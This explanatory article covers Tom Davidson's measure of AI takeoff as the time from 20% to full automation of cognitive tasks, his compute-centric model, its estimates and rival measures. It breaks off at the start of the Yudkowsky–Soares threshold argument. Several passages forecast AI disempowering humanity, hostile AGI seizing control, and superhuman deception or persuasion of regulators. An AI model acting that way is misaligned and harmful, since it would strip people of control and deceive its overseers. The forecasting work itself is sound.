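# Measuring AI takeoff as the time from 20% to 100% automation

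## What the measure counts, and why it counts ability rather than use

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from being useful at some kinds of work to matching or exceeding people at nearly all of them. Writers on AI risk have argued for years about how long it will last, often using different start and end points. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), defined both points in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). By his measure, takeoff starts when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and ends when it could do the same for all of them. His median estimate of the time between the two was about three years.

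Davidson released a draft in January 2023, along with a post on its main lessons, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, and published the finished work in June. It extends Bio Anchors, in which Ajeya Cotra used comparisons with brains and evolution to estimate how much computing power it would take to train a human-level AI, then forecast when developers would have that much. Davidson added a weaker AI to the forecast to measure the gap between it and human-level AI.

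The length of takeoff matters mostly because of what people could do in that time. In the full *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson argues that a short takeoff leaves less time to notice and act on early evidence that AI is dangerous, or even that it will be transformative. It also leaves less time for safety research on systems that resemble the dangerous ones but cannot yet cause a catastrophe, which he expects to be unusually valuable. Progress has less time to spread between companies and countries, so one of them is more likely to gain a decisive advantage. Weaker AI has less time to change the world first, for instance by shifting the balance between attack and defence in computer security. However, if the difficulty of building human-level AI stays fixed, a faster takeoff implies that it arrives later, because weaker systems will have done less to speed up the research. This delay partly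 compensates for the shorter takeoff.

### The definition, clause by clause

A *cognitive task* is any part of a person's work that the brain does, or that someone could in principle do remotely. That covers nearly all office work and much of the work that people must do in person. In Davidson's example of a plumber, turning the wrench is physical, but looking at and listening to the fault, choosing a plan, and deciding second by second what the hands should do are cognitive. AI could therefore reach 100% on this measure in a world without robots, where people would still do the physical work.

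Giving medical advice or checking a mathematical proof involves many subtasks, which may have subtasks of their own. Davidson counts tasks at the lowest level so that he never has to decide what it means for AI to do half a task.

The word *readily* limits how much an employer may have to change before the AI is useful. The engineering and workflow changes must be profitable, and an organisation that made them a priority must be able to finish them within a year. If a hospital would have to spend three years rebuilding its records before AI could do its scheduling, then AI cannot readily do that scheduling, however well it performs in a demonstration.

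AI can *perform* a task once some system can do it, but it can *automate* the task only when there is also the computing power to run enough copies to replace everyone doing it. If people write a billion emails a day, the copies together must be able to write more than a billion equally useful ones. This requirement can grow as automation proceeds, because if people freed from email take up programming, AI has more programmers to replace.

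Davidson uses "AGI" to mean AI (one system or many together) that can readily perform about 100% of cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. His term "100%-AI" means AGI plus enough chips to replace everybody, and "20%-AI" applies the same idea to a fifth of the work. In most of his scenarios the chip requirement changes little, because a world with the computing power to train AGI can also run an enormous number of copies. The requirement matters more if training AGI turns out to take little computing power.

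Davidson left price out of the definition because he expected that AI able to do a task would almost always do it for less than a person. When he wrote, a standard AI chip rented for about $1 an hour, and a common estimate of the brain's processing power was roughly ten such chips. Running the equivalent of a human brain would therefore cost about $10 an hour, and the cost would fall over time. He noted that his expectation could be wrong if demand for chips pushed their price back up, or if the first AI able to do some valuable task was very expensive to run. In the second case, he wrote, the date when automation becomes profitable would be more meaningful to track.

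That leaves the percentage. A count of tasks is useless without some way of saying that diagnosing a patient matters more than renaming a file, and Davidson's way is to look at pay:

weight of a task = total pay people earn while doing it ÷ total pay people earn

A person's pay for a task is the time they spend on it multiplied by their hourly wage. The finished report weights tasks by pay in 2020, while the January post uses economic value in 2022, though the choice of year hardly matters. Critics have objected to keeping the weights fixed after that year. This affects the measure a good deal, because a task keeps its weight even after AI has made it nearly free, and tasks invented later have no weight.

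### A worked example

Take an invented economy with three occupations, and for simplicity treat all paid time as cognitive.

| Occupation | Workers | Pay each | Total pay | Time spent on tasks AI can readily do | Weight of those tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 10 | $100,000 | $1m | 40% (standard contracts) | 8% |
| Nurses | 40 | $50,000 | $2m | 20% (writing up records) | 8% |
| Plumbers | 40 | $50,000 | $2m | 10% (quotes and bookings) | 4% |
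| Whole economy | 90 | | $5m | | 20% |

The lawyers earn $400,000 of their $1m drafting standard contracts, the nurses earn another $400,000 keeping records, and the plumbers earn $200,000 handling quotes and bookings. Together these tasks account for 20% of the $5m that everyone earns, so AI in this economy can readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks, even though it cannot do the whole job of any lawyer, nurse or plumber.

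The measure weights work by pay, so an hour of a lawyer's time counts twice as much as an hour of a nurse's. If every hour counted equally, the same AI would score just under 18%.

The table so far shows only what AI can perform. That work would occupy 16 people full time: four lawyers, eight nurses and four plumbers. If there were only enough chips to run the equivalent of eight people, AI could automate at most 12% of the economy's tasks, by taking over the contracts and quotes but not the nurses' records. It would reach 20% when someone built more chips or made the software run on fewer, even if the AI became no more capable.

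Rational Animations' *When will AI automate all mental work, and how fast?* (2025), a video for a general audience, presents the measure in terms of cognitive labour, which is close to Davidson's meaning. Other popular accounts describe the starting point as AI that can do 20% of *jobs*, which would let employers replace whole occupations making up a fifth of the wage bill. In the scenario the table describes, everyone still has a job, but everyone's job has changed somewhat. This pattern fits 2018 work by Erik Brynjolfsson, cited by Davidson, which found that most occupations include some tasks that machine learning could automate but few could be automated from end to end.

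### Why the count starts at 20%

Davidson calls the 20% starting point fairly arbitrary, but he has reasons for choosing a value near it. AI might reach 5% through one or two isolated successes, such as self-driving vehicles, which would be little evidence about AI in general. By 50%, AI might already be transforming the world, so a measurement that started there would miss much of the takeoff.

Davidson estimates that 20%-AI could readily add about $10 trillion a year to world output if firms deployed it wherever it was profitable. World output is about $100 trillion a year, and roughly half of that pays for human labour, so the estimate is a fifth of $50 trillion. This rough figure is somewhat high because many tasks have a physical component that AI alone cannot take over. It is also somewhat low because AI, being cheaper to run than people are to employ, would probably do more of each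 task than people did before. The $10 trillion is a gain in total output, so it is consistent with the Baumol effect, which leads economists to expect automated tasks to shrink as a share of spending once they become cheap.

The same arithmetic gives the rule of thumb that each percentage point of cognitive tasks is worth about $0.5 trillion a year. Davidson used it to argue that the AI of early 2023 could not readily automate even 1% of them, because its market was worth at most about $100 billion.

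Davidson also offers an alternative for people who dislike any fixed starting point. In his slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, he works backwards from full automation and gives the pace of change at several points before it. In his model's median results, world output doubles every 21 years, much as it does today, when AI is ten years from being able to automate everything. The doubling time falls to 8.4 years with five years left, 2.4 years with two years left, and about eight months in the last year. Over the same decade, the doubling time for AI software, meaning how much a given amount of computing power achieves, falls from 2.9 years to about ten weeks. The output figures are surely too fast, as Davidson acknowledges, because the model has no delay between developing an AI and putting it to work, but they still show the same acceleration as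 the measure that starts at 20%.

### Ability and use

Both ends of the interval are defined by what AI *could* automate, whether or not anyone has used it to do so. Davidson calls this *capabilities takeoff*, which is how fast AI's abilities grow as they approach and pass human level. *Impact takeoff* is how fast AI's effects on the economy or the world grow over the same period.

Capabilities takeoff can be fast while impact takeoff is slow, or the reverse. The first would happen if AI's abilities rose rapidly while regulation and caution kept it out of most workplaces, and those barriers came down gradually over decades. For the reverse, Davidson imagines rules so strict that AI has almost no economic effect until an AGI with aims hostile to human interests forcibly takes control. AI's abilities would have grown for years, but their impact would come all at once.

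Davidson expected that, for AI that does what its developers intend, impact would lag behind ability. In the January post he guessed that there would be about three years between 20%-AI and 100%-AI, and about ten years between firms actually using AI for 20% of economic tasks and using it for more than 95%. New technologies have usually taken decades to show up in growth figures, workers and organisations facing replacement will resist, and people will hesitate to hand over important decisions even to systems they have good evidence to trust. He was not confident about this, partly because a superhuman AI might be good at persuading regulators to allow its use. He expected little lag within AI research, since there are fewer rules there and the labs have strong reasons to use their own systems.

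Davidson thinks impact takeoff is probably more important than capability takeoff, but he forecasts capability takeoff because he trusts that forecast more. Any forecast of impact has to start with a forecast of capabilities and then add assumptions about how much missing equipment, regulators, and the tedious work of fitting AI into a business will hold it back. Those assumptions differ between fields. A shortage of laboratories might keep AGI from speeding up technology very much without stopping it from giving its owner a large military advantage. An analyst who has a forecast of capabilities can judge the impact on each field separately.

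Ability is harder to measure than use. Statisticians publish economic output every quarter, but nobody publishes the share of cognitive tasks that AI could readily automate. Davidson says his capability measures are mostly not measurable in any straightforward way. He also acknowledges a risk that they are made-up concepts from a growth model with no real counterpart outside it, though he believed they would have one. If they don't, a forecast of three years doesn't refer to anything real, however good the model behind it.

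### Other ways to measure takeoff

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) made takeoff a standard topic, measured takeoff from about the point where Davidson's measure ends. According to the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 6*, Bostrom's fourth chapter is about how long it would take to go from human-level machine intelligence to a radically superintelligent one. A slow takeoff would last decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Davidson thinks this period would probably last less than a year, but he thinks the larger disagreement is about the period before it, when AI goes from below human level but already hugely valuable to human level. "Fast takeoff" can refer to either period, and someone could consistently expect Davidson's to last ten years and Bostrom's a few weeks.

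Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a test in 2018 that uses only economic output. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, or over eight years before it does so within two. The test is attractive because there is a historical record to compare with. The Industrial Revolution counts as slow, and AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* reports only two periods in which output apparently failed a test of this form. One is between 4000 and 3000 BC, and the other, based on very sparse data, is between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture.

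A takeoff that is slow by Christiano's definition can still be very quick. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *a slow takeoff might still look fast* works through a case in which AI is a perfect substitute for people and its output triples every year. World output first doubles within a year when AI goes from producing as much as all humans to producing three times as much, which raises the total from two units to four. In the four years before that, AI grew from almost nothing to parity, which nearly doubled the total, and ordinary human growth supplied the rest. This meets Christiano's condition for a slow takeoff, even though AI went from about 1% of human output to 300% of it in five years.

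Davidson also reports a second, economic measure, the time for annual growth in world output to rise from 5% to 20%. Recent growth has been about 3%, and the five-year average last exceeded 5% in 1974, so sustained 5% growth would clearly be unusual, leaving aside recoveries from wars and disasters. At 20%, he expects people would struggle to keep up. Output growth is easy to observe but can lag far behind the technology. In his model, if factories, machines and technology stayed as they are, even unlimited cognitive work would raise output only about fourfold.

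Kokotajlo (2020) had earlier made the fullest case against using output, in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*. He argues that people worried about AI should try to date the "point of no return", when humanity loses most of its ability to reduce the risk. Advancing AI would cause both faster growth and the point of no return, but possibly through different abilities and with different delays. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run is far too expensive to replace ordinary workers, but it might still be well worth the cost to a political faction that wanted a brilliant strategist. Speeding up the world economy takes time because people have to design products, test them and build factories, while wars and political takeovers are sometimes over in a year or two. Kokotajlo also gives the example of European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the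 Americas and dominated the oceans, but world output was still on roughly the path it had followed since antiquity, and growth did not really pick up until around 1850.

He offers the colonial case as an analogy without relying on it, and he grants that the point of no return could also come after growth accelerates. His argument that the two are loosely connected seems sound, and Davidson largely accepts it. Davidson estimated about a 15% chance that AI would become able to disempower humanity before its yearly economic impact outside AI research reached $3 trillion, which is what automating about 6% of cognitive tasks would be worth.

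Kokotajlo would replace the output test with a list of conditions. He would call takeoff slow to the extent that, in the run-up to the point of no return, there are smaller failures to learn from, the leading AI systems are diverse, many people are alarmed, several projects are near the front, and the world has already become strange. Davidson's interval is easier to calculate, but it shares some of the output test's problems because it also weights abilities by what employers pay for them. Skill at deception counts for little in wage statistics but could matter a great deal to whether people keep control. Davidson says his framework cannot predict when AI will become superhuman at persuasion or deception, or when an AI with the wrong aims would be able to kill everyone.

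He roughly estimated that AI would be able to perform more than 60% of cognitive tasks, and probably more than 85%, before it could disempower humanity. He thought it would very likely have that power by the time it could automate everything. He also expected clear warnings to come probably some time after the 20% mark. If he is right on both counts, the time available for acting on a warning is shorter than the full interval, because it starts after 20% and ends before 100%.

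## The case for about three years

Davidson's best guess is that training AI that can perform every cognitive task takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI that can perform a fifth of them. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms. The length of takeoff then depends on how quickly developers increase the effective compute used in their largest training run. Davidson simulates this growth, and his median estimate of the time needed to cover the factor of 10,000 is about three years.

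### Distance over speed

He measures both quantities in *effective compute*, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Computing power is counted in FLOPs, which are single arithmetic operations. If the algorithms of 2025 need one FLOP to do what took ten in 2020, each FLOP in 2025 counts as ten. Better algorithms and more computing power are therefore interchangeable. Liu and Writer, in their script for the Rational Animations video, point out that developers could get a 10,000-fold increase from 1,000 times more computing power and algorithms ten times as efficient, or the other way round.

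The *training requirement* of an AI is the number of FLOP needed to train it with 2020 algorithms. The *effective compute gap* is the ratio between the training requirement of AGI and that of AI that can readily perform 20% of tasks. Davidson estimates that the gap is four orders of magnitude (OOMs), a factor of 10,000, after comparing successive language models and brains of different sizes. He thinks anything from one to eight OOMs is plausible.

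Three things determine the effective compute in the largest training run:

effective compute = algorithm efficiency × computing power per dollar × dollars spent

Because the three multiply together, their growth rates add. The time it takes to cross the gap is then:

interval ≈ effective compute gap ÷ (growth of algorithm efficiency + growth of computing power per dollar + growth of dollars spent)

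The *Takeoff speeds report* begins with a simple example. Suppose AGI has a training requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP and some weaker AI has one of 10³⁰, so that the gap is six OOMs. Suppose also that spending on training grows at 30%, computing power per dollar at 40% and algorithm efficiency at 40%, which makes 110% in total. These are instantaneous growth rates, which compound continuously and can simply be added up. Something that grows at an instantaneous rate of 110% becomes e^1.1 times larger every year, which is about three times, or just under half an OOM. A millionfold increase therefore takes:

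ln(1,000,000) ÷ 1.1 = 13.8 ÷ 1.1 ≈ 12.6 years

Davidson rounds this to 13.

The same method gives 11 to 15 years for a gap of four orders of magnitude if it uses the growth rates in Bio Anchors, the earlier forecast that Davidson was extending. Bio Anchors assumes that all three components grow at about 28% a year until spending on training reaches 1% of US output, after which that spending grows at 3% a year. Davidson thought this was too slow for the period that matters, because people would invest much more in AI once they saw what it was worth.

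### How fast people could cross the gap without help from AI

When Davidson wrote, the world was investing tens of billions of dollars a year in AI hardware and software. He believed that AI short of AGI could add tens of trillions a year to world output. He argued that governments and large companies would "wake up" to this gap by the time AI was producing such sums, and probably much earlier, after impressive demonstrations. From then on, investment would grow about as fast as industry could absorb it. In 2022, for example, there would not have been enough AI chips for someone to buy $100 billion worth.

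His estimates of growth after the wake-up are as follows.

| What grows | Instantaneous rate | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the world's computing power in the largest training run | about 75%, up to a ceiling | Growth from 2012 to 2018, reduced because further scaling is harder to engineer |
| Number of chips in the world | about 22% | Revenue growth at the chipmaker TSMC, wartime munitions output, time to build a chip factory |
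| Computing power per dollar | about 25%, rising slowly | Past returns to chip research |
| Algorithm efficiency | about 31% | Past returns to software research |

The first two rows together give the growth in spending on the largest training run. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson calls figures like these "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data". The munitions comparison is an example of such data. Countries in the Second World War mostly increased munitions output by 20% to 45% a year, but they did it partly by converting existing factories, which nobody can do for advanced chips.

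For the last two rows he used a standard economic model of research, in which each doubling of the total research ever done in a field doubles performance a fixed number of times. Between 2006 and 2022, cumulative spending on chip research grew 5.4% a year and the computing power per dollar of graphics chips grew 28% a year, so each doubling of research produced about 5.2 doublings of performance per dollar.

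The data on software was worse. One widely used measure was the computing power needed to reach a fixed score at recognising images. Efficiency by that measure had grown at 52% a year, while spending on computer vision research grew at about 20%, so efficiency doubled about 2.5 times for each doubling of spending. Davidson halved this to 1.25, following Cotra, who argued that researchers can quickly tell whether they are improving on a known benchmark, and would be less efficient at reducing the computing power needed for something nobody has done yet.

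Extra money speeds up chip research slowly in this model because progress depends on the total spent since the field began. If annual spending growth rose from 5% to 17%, the total's growth rate would take about eight years to pass 10%. Davidson says the resulting forecast feels a little slow, since budgets might more than double in one jump once the world recognizes AI's importance. But he doubts that the field could use that much new money productively.

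The four rates add up to about 150%, or roughly 0.7 OOMs a year. That pace lasts only while the largest run is taking a growing share of the world's computing power. Once the share reaches its ceiling, the pace drops to about 0.4 OOMs a year. In Davidson's toy model, the growing share covers one of the four OOMs. The other three must come from more chips, better chips and better algorithms, which takes about eight years at 0.4 OOMs a year. If the gap were only two OOMs, crossing it would take two or three years, because the growing share would cover half of it. These estimates assume no help from AI, as if developers built the systems only to demonstrate them.

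How much room there is to increase the share therefore matters a great deal. The largest publicly known training run in mid-2022 used about 2×10²⁴ FLOP. An estimate made for Davidson put the yearly capacity of all the world's chips at between 2×10²⁸ and 2×10²⁹ FLOP, and he thought a single run could realistically use up to a tenth of this. In principle, then, a training run could have used at least 1,000 times more computing power without any new chips. He expected this factor to fall to between 10 and 100 by 2030, as training budgets grew faster than the supply of chips.

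If there is still a lot of room to scale up training when 20%-AI arrives, and the gap is small, the interval could be very short. Davidson imagines one big buyer taking most of a year's output from TSMC or Nvidia and training a system with 100 times the computing power of any before it. Scaling up training earlier, while AI is still not very capable, would prevent this by leaving no room to do so later. He does not recommend it, partly because very large training runs might cause the wake-up and bring AGI forward by many years.

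### The Full Takeoff Model

The toy model leaves out AI's ability to do some of the research needed to improve it, which makes AI different from most technologies. To include this, Davidson built an economic simulation called the Full Takeoff Model. The research group Epoch AI wrote the code, ran the simulations and set up a website where anyone can enter their own assumptions, according to its *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, on a companion site, sets out the three equations at the model's core, which economists call production functions. They cover goods and services, chip research and software research. In each, output depends on labour, capital (machines and equipment), effective compute and how much of the work AI has automated.

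The simulation moves forward in short steps, and each step goes round the same loop.

1. The effective compute in the largest training run so far determines which tasks AI can perform. With Davidson's best-guess values, 10³² FLOP is enough for 20% of tasks and 10³⁶ for all of them. Each further OOM adds more tasks than the one before.
2. The supply of computing power determines how many copies can run, and so how many of these tasks AI can automate. This is rarely the limit.
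3. AI takes over the automated tasks and people move to the others. The economy produces more, and so do the people and AI systems doing chip and software research.
4. The research yields better chips and more efficient algorithms. The larger economy buys more chips, some of which go into training.
5. The next training run therefore has more effective compute, and AI can perform more tasks.

Below 20%, Davidson makes the curve steeper than he believes it is. The distance from 1% to 20% of tasks is half the distance from 20% to 100%, so in the best-guess case AI reaches 1% at about 10³⁰ FLOP. He would have guessed that the two distances were about equal, or that the lower one was larger. But with a wider lower range, many combinations of inputs would have implied that the AI of 2022 could already do much more than 1% of the world's cognitive work, which seemed unlikely given its revenues.

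The wake-up occurs when AI can readily automate 6% of tasks, another value Davidson chose by judgement. Before then, the amount of labour and equipment in chip research grows by about 4% a year, and the number of people in software research by about 20%. Afterwards these rates rise to 17% and 25%, and the largest training run starts taking a rapidly growing share of the world's chips. The interval doesn't start until 20%, so investment is already growing at the faster rates by then.

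The effects of human effort and automation multiply. If rising investment doubles the human input to chip research and automation doubles the effective input again, the total quadruples. Economic growth also raises spending on training, because training budgets are a share of output. If output growth rises from 3% to 7%, growth in training spending also rises by four percentage points.

Davidson also included factors that slow progress. Some tasks in the economy and in chip research need equipment, which neither people nor AI can replace, and software research needs computers to run experiments. Researchers duplicate each other's work, so doubling their number less than doubles their progress. A new chip design takes time to reach production. But he also assumed that AI research is somewhat easier to automate than the rest of the economy, which speeds progress up. When AI can automate 20%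 of all cognitive tasks, it might already have automated 40% of those in AI research.

In the model, AI systems can also make up for less training by thinking for longer. OpenAI had found that letting a system write 100 solutions to a maths problem and then picking the best improved its results as much as making the system 30 times larger. With Davidson's best-guess values, a world that could train AGI could also run about ten trillion copies of it, so it would have plenty of computing power for extra thinking. He thought this could make the training run needed for full automation 10 to 1,000 times smaller, or possibly smaller still. Including this effect makes the best-guess date of 100%-AI about five years earlier.

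The interval in the Full Takeoff Model is about five years with best-guess values. If AI gives no help, it is about 12 years in Davidson's summary, or 14.0 years in a table in the full report. Both figures are longer than the toy model's eight years because of the delays and duplicated effort. AI's contribution to its own development and to the wider economy therefore accounts for nearly all the difference between a takeoff of more than a decade and one of five years.

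Davidson estimates that AI's help shortens the time from 20% to 100% automation by a factor of about 2.5 overall, but the effect varies a lot between the five scenarios compared in the *Takeoff speeds report*. When AGI is easy to develop and the other inputs are at their best guesses, the interval is 3.7 years with AI's help and 16.5 without it, a ratio of more than four. When the difficulty is medium and the other inputs are conservative, the interval is 27.0 years with AI's help and 46.5 without it, a ratio of less than two.

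### Ten thousand runs

A single run with best-guess inputs doesn't show how uncertain the result is, so Davidson and Epoch AI ran the model 10,000 times with randomly drawn inputs, a method known as Monte Carlo analysis. Each input had a best guess, a conservative value that makes takeoff slower, and an aggressive value that makes it faster. Half of the draws fell between the conservative value and the best guess, and half between the best guess and the aggressive value. Within each half, ranges with the same ratio between their upper and lower ends were equally likely. For example, the return to software research has a best guess of 1.25 and ranges from 0.8 to 5, so a value between 1.25 and 2.5 was as likely as one between 2.5 and 5.

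Some inputs were correlated. If spending on software research grew quickly in a run, spending on chips usually did too. Runs in which AGI was hard to train tended to have wider gaps and slower growth of investment. Davidson thinks he made these correlations too strong, which exaggerates the extreme results. But no input could fall outside its chosen range, which excludes some extreme cases.

The training requirements for AGI came from Bio Anchors, raised tenfold because AGI is a more demanding target than the "transformative AI" that Cotra was forecasting. The median was about 10³⁶ FLOP. Liu and Writer calculate that the fastest supercomputer of 2022 would have had to start in the Jurassic period to finish even a run of 10³⁴ FLOP by now, a hundredth of the median. Such requirements can be met only with better algorithms, better chips and far more chips.

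If a run implied that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or more than 5% of AI research, the program kept the training requirement and redrew the other inputs. This rule also affected the results, mostly by removing wide gaps. For example, if AGI takes 10³⁰ FLOP and the gap is eight OOMs, then 20%-AI takes only 10²² FLOP, which developers had passed long before 2022 without producing such an AI.

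The table shows the interval in years. In the main set of runs, for example, 10% had an interval shorter than 0.8 years. The last column gives Davidson's own probabilities, which he reached by adjusting the main results.

| Percentile | Main runs | Main runs, counting AI R&D tasks only | Runs with AGI requirement near 10³¹ FLOP | Davidson's own view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
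| 20% | 1.2 | 2.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 2.9 | 4.3 | 1.7 | 3 |
| 80% | 7.6 | 9.6 | 3.9 | 10 |
| 90% | 12.5 | 14.6 | 6.1 | 20 |

The median of 2.9 years is well below the best-guess result of five, for two reasons. Redrawing the inputs lowered the median gap from 4 OOMs to 3.3, which on its own shortens the interval to about four years. The random draws also included cases in which AI research is much easier to automate than other work, and these brought the median down to about three. In those cases, AI is doing most of the research by the time it can do 20% of the world's cognitive tasks, so progress is already very fast when the interval begins.

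The same effect explains why the figures for AI R&D are higher. They cover the time from AI that could automate 20% of the tasks in AI research to AI that could automate all of them. That period starts earlier, when people are still doing nearly all the research and progress is slower.

In 10% to 20% of the main runs, the interval is less than a year. Most of these runs either combine a small gap with plenty of room to use a larger share of the world's chips, or begin with AI research already largely automated.

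All these figures cover only runs in which 100%-AI arrives before 2100, which excludes at least a tenth of the main runs. The interval tends to be longer when AGI is harder to develop, so including the excluded runs would probably raise the top end of the range but change the median much less.

The median date for 100%-AI in the main runs is 2043. Liu and Writer combine this with the three-year median to describe a future in which AI could do 20% of human labour by 2040 and all of it by 2043. This is a reasonable illustration, but the two medians come from separate rankings of the runs, so the model does not imply that takeoff would take three years if 100%-AI arrived in 2043. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives medians of 3.6 years and 2045. The difference between 2.9 and 3.6 years is trivial compared with a range from under one year to more than twelve.

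The amount of compute needed to train AGI makes a much bigger difference. Davidson knew that some people thought his median of 10³⁶ FLOP was too high, so he repeated the analysis with a median of about 10³¹. The median interval fell to 1.7 years, and the median date of 100%-AI moved from 2043 to late 2033.

### From the model to Davidson's own probabilities

Davidson did not simply adopt the model's output. He made two adjustments by eye, in opposite directions, for things that the model leaves out.

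He added about ten percentage points to the chance of an interval shorter than a year, mostly because AI might improve in a sudden jump and cross even a wide gap very quickly. He estimated about a 6% chance of a large jump around human level, meaning more than ten years of progress at the previous rate occurring at once. He also made the interval about 30% longer in general, to allow for the time developers would need to start using new systems in their own research, the time people would need to move to other work after AI took over their tasks, and tedious jobs such as gathering training data.

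The two adjustments nearly cancel at the median, which stays at three years, but they widen the range on both sides. Davidson now gives a 10% chance that the interval is shorter than about four months and a 10% chance that it is longer than 20 years. These figures allow for ordinary testing and gradual release of new systems, but not for an unusually large effort to slow down out of fear of a catastrophe. If he expected such an effort, his estimate would be longer.

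The interval could be short even if AI improves without sudden jumps. Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* considers only futures with smooth progress, and still gives about a 15% chance that the interval is shorter than a year and about a 60% chance that it is shorter than five. Paul Christiano argued in 2018 that a slightly worse AI would come before any extremely capable one and would already transform the world. Davidson agrees, but points out that the slightly worse AI could come a year earlier or only a second earlier.

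If he thought AGI would take only about 10³¹ FLOP to train, he would put the chance of an interval under one year at about 40%, and under three years at about 70%. Given his actual views on training requirements, his estimates are about 25% and 50%. He described all these numbers as still in flux and expected that further arguments could easily change them a lot.

### Easier AGI, shorter interval

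The difficulty of training AGI affects the interval partly by limiting the gap in effective compute, which has to fit between the AI that already exists and AGI. Davidson thought that 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute, about 300 times the largest run of 2022, would still not be enough to automate 20% of tasks. The gap must then be less than nine OOMs if AGI takes 10³⁶ FLOP, and less than three if it takes 10³⁰, unless the starting point is lower than he thought. His best guess for the gap therefore falls to two or three OOMs when AGI takes only 10³⁰ FLOP, and rises to five or six when it takes 10³⁸ or more.

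If AGI is easier to build, going from 20% to 100% automation will also be faster. If 20%-AI arrives early, the largest training runs will still be using only a small part of the world's computing power, so developers can make them much larger just by using more of it. If it arrives late, developers will probably have done most of this expansion already.

Davidson uses this to argue against an interval of decades. He finds it hard to believe that decades will pass between AI worth tens of trillions of dollars a year and AGI, unless AGI takes an enormous amount of computing power to train. If AI is worth that much, people will invest heavily in it and it will speed up its own development, so the largest training run will grow quickly. Unless AGI is extremely hard to train, the largest run will then reach it within about ten years. When he experimented with the model, he found it difficult to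 get an interval longer than ten years without assuming that training AGI would take at least 10³⁸ FLOP with 2020 algorithms.

The argument is persuasive, but it depends on money and automated research producing faster progress. Davidson lists reasons they might not: new researchers may need years before they can contribute, chip production may be very hard to expand, and the tasks AI still can't do may hold up all the others.

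### A shorter interval, a later arrival

In the model's runs, easy AGI tends to arrive soon and to have a short interval. But if the difficulty of AGI stays the same and only the gap changes, a shorter interval goes with later AGI. Suppose AGI takes 10³⁶ FLOP. With a gap of four OOMs, AI reaches 20% of tasks at 10³² FLOP and helps with research from then on. With a gap of two, AI doesn't reach 20% until 10³⁴ FLOP, and people have to do most of the work up to that point themselves, so the interval starts much later, though it is short.

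Using the model, Davidson found that shortening the interval by two years in this way delays 100%-AI by about three years. For example, if 20%-AI would otherwise arrive in 2035 and 100%-AI in 2040, a narrower gap that cut the interval to three years would move those dates to 2040 and 2043. People would have two fewer years between the milestones, but five more years before the first.

The same help from weaker AI is the largest reason Davidson's dates are earlier than those in Bio Anchors. With an AGI requirement of about 10³⁶ FLOP and a gap of four orders of magnitude, the Full Takeoff Model puts 100%-AI in 2044, while Bio Anchors puts transformative AI, a somewhat easier target, in 2050. Davidson attributes about six years to this help. Some of the other changes to the forecast add to that effect, and others offset part of it.

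### What the calculation assumes

The approach assumes that some amount of computing power would have been enough to train AGI with the ideas of 2020, if experts had been given two to five years to experiment with it. On this assumption, progress in algorithms only reduces the amount needed. If AGI needs a fundamentally different approach, there may be no amount that works and so no gap to measure. In defence of the assumption, Liu and Writer point to the progress from GPT-1, which struggled to connect several sentences in 2018, to GPT-4, which could write whole news articles in 2023. GPT-4 used an improved version of much the same algorithm and about a million times more computing power. This is good evidence that scale can achieve a great deal, but not that it would be enough for AGI.

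Davidson also assumes that abilities improve smoothly as effective compute increases. He tries to correct for this with an adjustment for sudden jumps, but he chose its size by judgement. The adjustment accounts for much of the probability he gives to an interval of a few months.

The model leaves out data. Besides computing power, training AI to do a new kind of work may require examples of the work or simulated environments to practise in. If these take a long time to produce, the interval will be longer than the model implies, but it could be shorter if developers can produce them quickly. Rising investment and help from AI would also speed up the production of data. However, unlike algorithm efficiency and computing power per dollar, the supply of high-quality data was not already doubling every one to three years.

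In the simulation, AI starts work as soon as it can. Real delays would postpone the help that early systems give to research, and so lengthen the interval. Davidson expected little delay in AI research or chip manufacturing, because neither has customers who must be persuaded to trust the AI. Delays might also be longer for weak systems than for strong ones, which would make AI's effects on the world arrive more suddenly. The simulation also moves people to other tasks as soon as AI takes over theirs. This matters little if AI takes over parts of many jobs, because people can carry on with the rest of their work, but more if AI replaces whole occupations.

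Finally, the model leaves out decisions about whether a larger training run is worth its cost. It assumes that spending follows one fixed path before the wake-up and a faster one after it, and Davidson himself calls these assumptions "hacky". If investors lost confidence halfway across the gap, or governments began to fund training on a wartime scale, the interval could be very different even if he were right about how hard AGI is to build.

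## The case for a much shorter interval

In the Full Takeoff Model, AI improves smoothly as developers put more effective compute into training. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think AI's abilities could instead jump. A large enough jump would take AI from well below 20% of cognitive tasks to nearly all of them, so 20%-AI would hardly exist as a separate stage. Other forecasters expect a short interval even without a jump. They expect AI to be doing most of its own research by the time it can do 20% of the wider economy's tasks, and to need only months after that to reach 100%.

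### Thresholds and new methods

Yudkowsky and Soares compare intelligence to a nuclear chain reaction in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). A splitting uranium atom releases neutrons, which can split other atoms. If each neutron leads on average to 0.99 new ones, then after a thousand generations about one neutron is left for every 23,000 at the start. If the average is 1.01, there are about 21,000 for every one at the start. A little more uranium is enough to move from the first case to the second, though the physics is the same. They call this a threshold effect.

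People who argue for a much shorter interval take the difference between humans and chimpanzees as evidence that intelligence has at least one threshold where a small improvement greatly expands what a mind can do. The two species have similar anatomy and similar brains, but only humans have built reactors and flown to the Moon. An AI just below a threshold like this might be worth little to employers, while a slightly better one could do almost any job.

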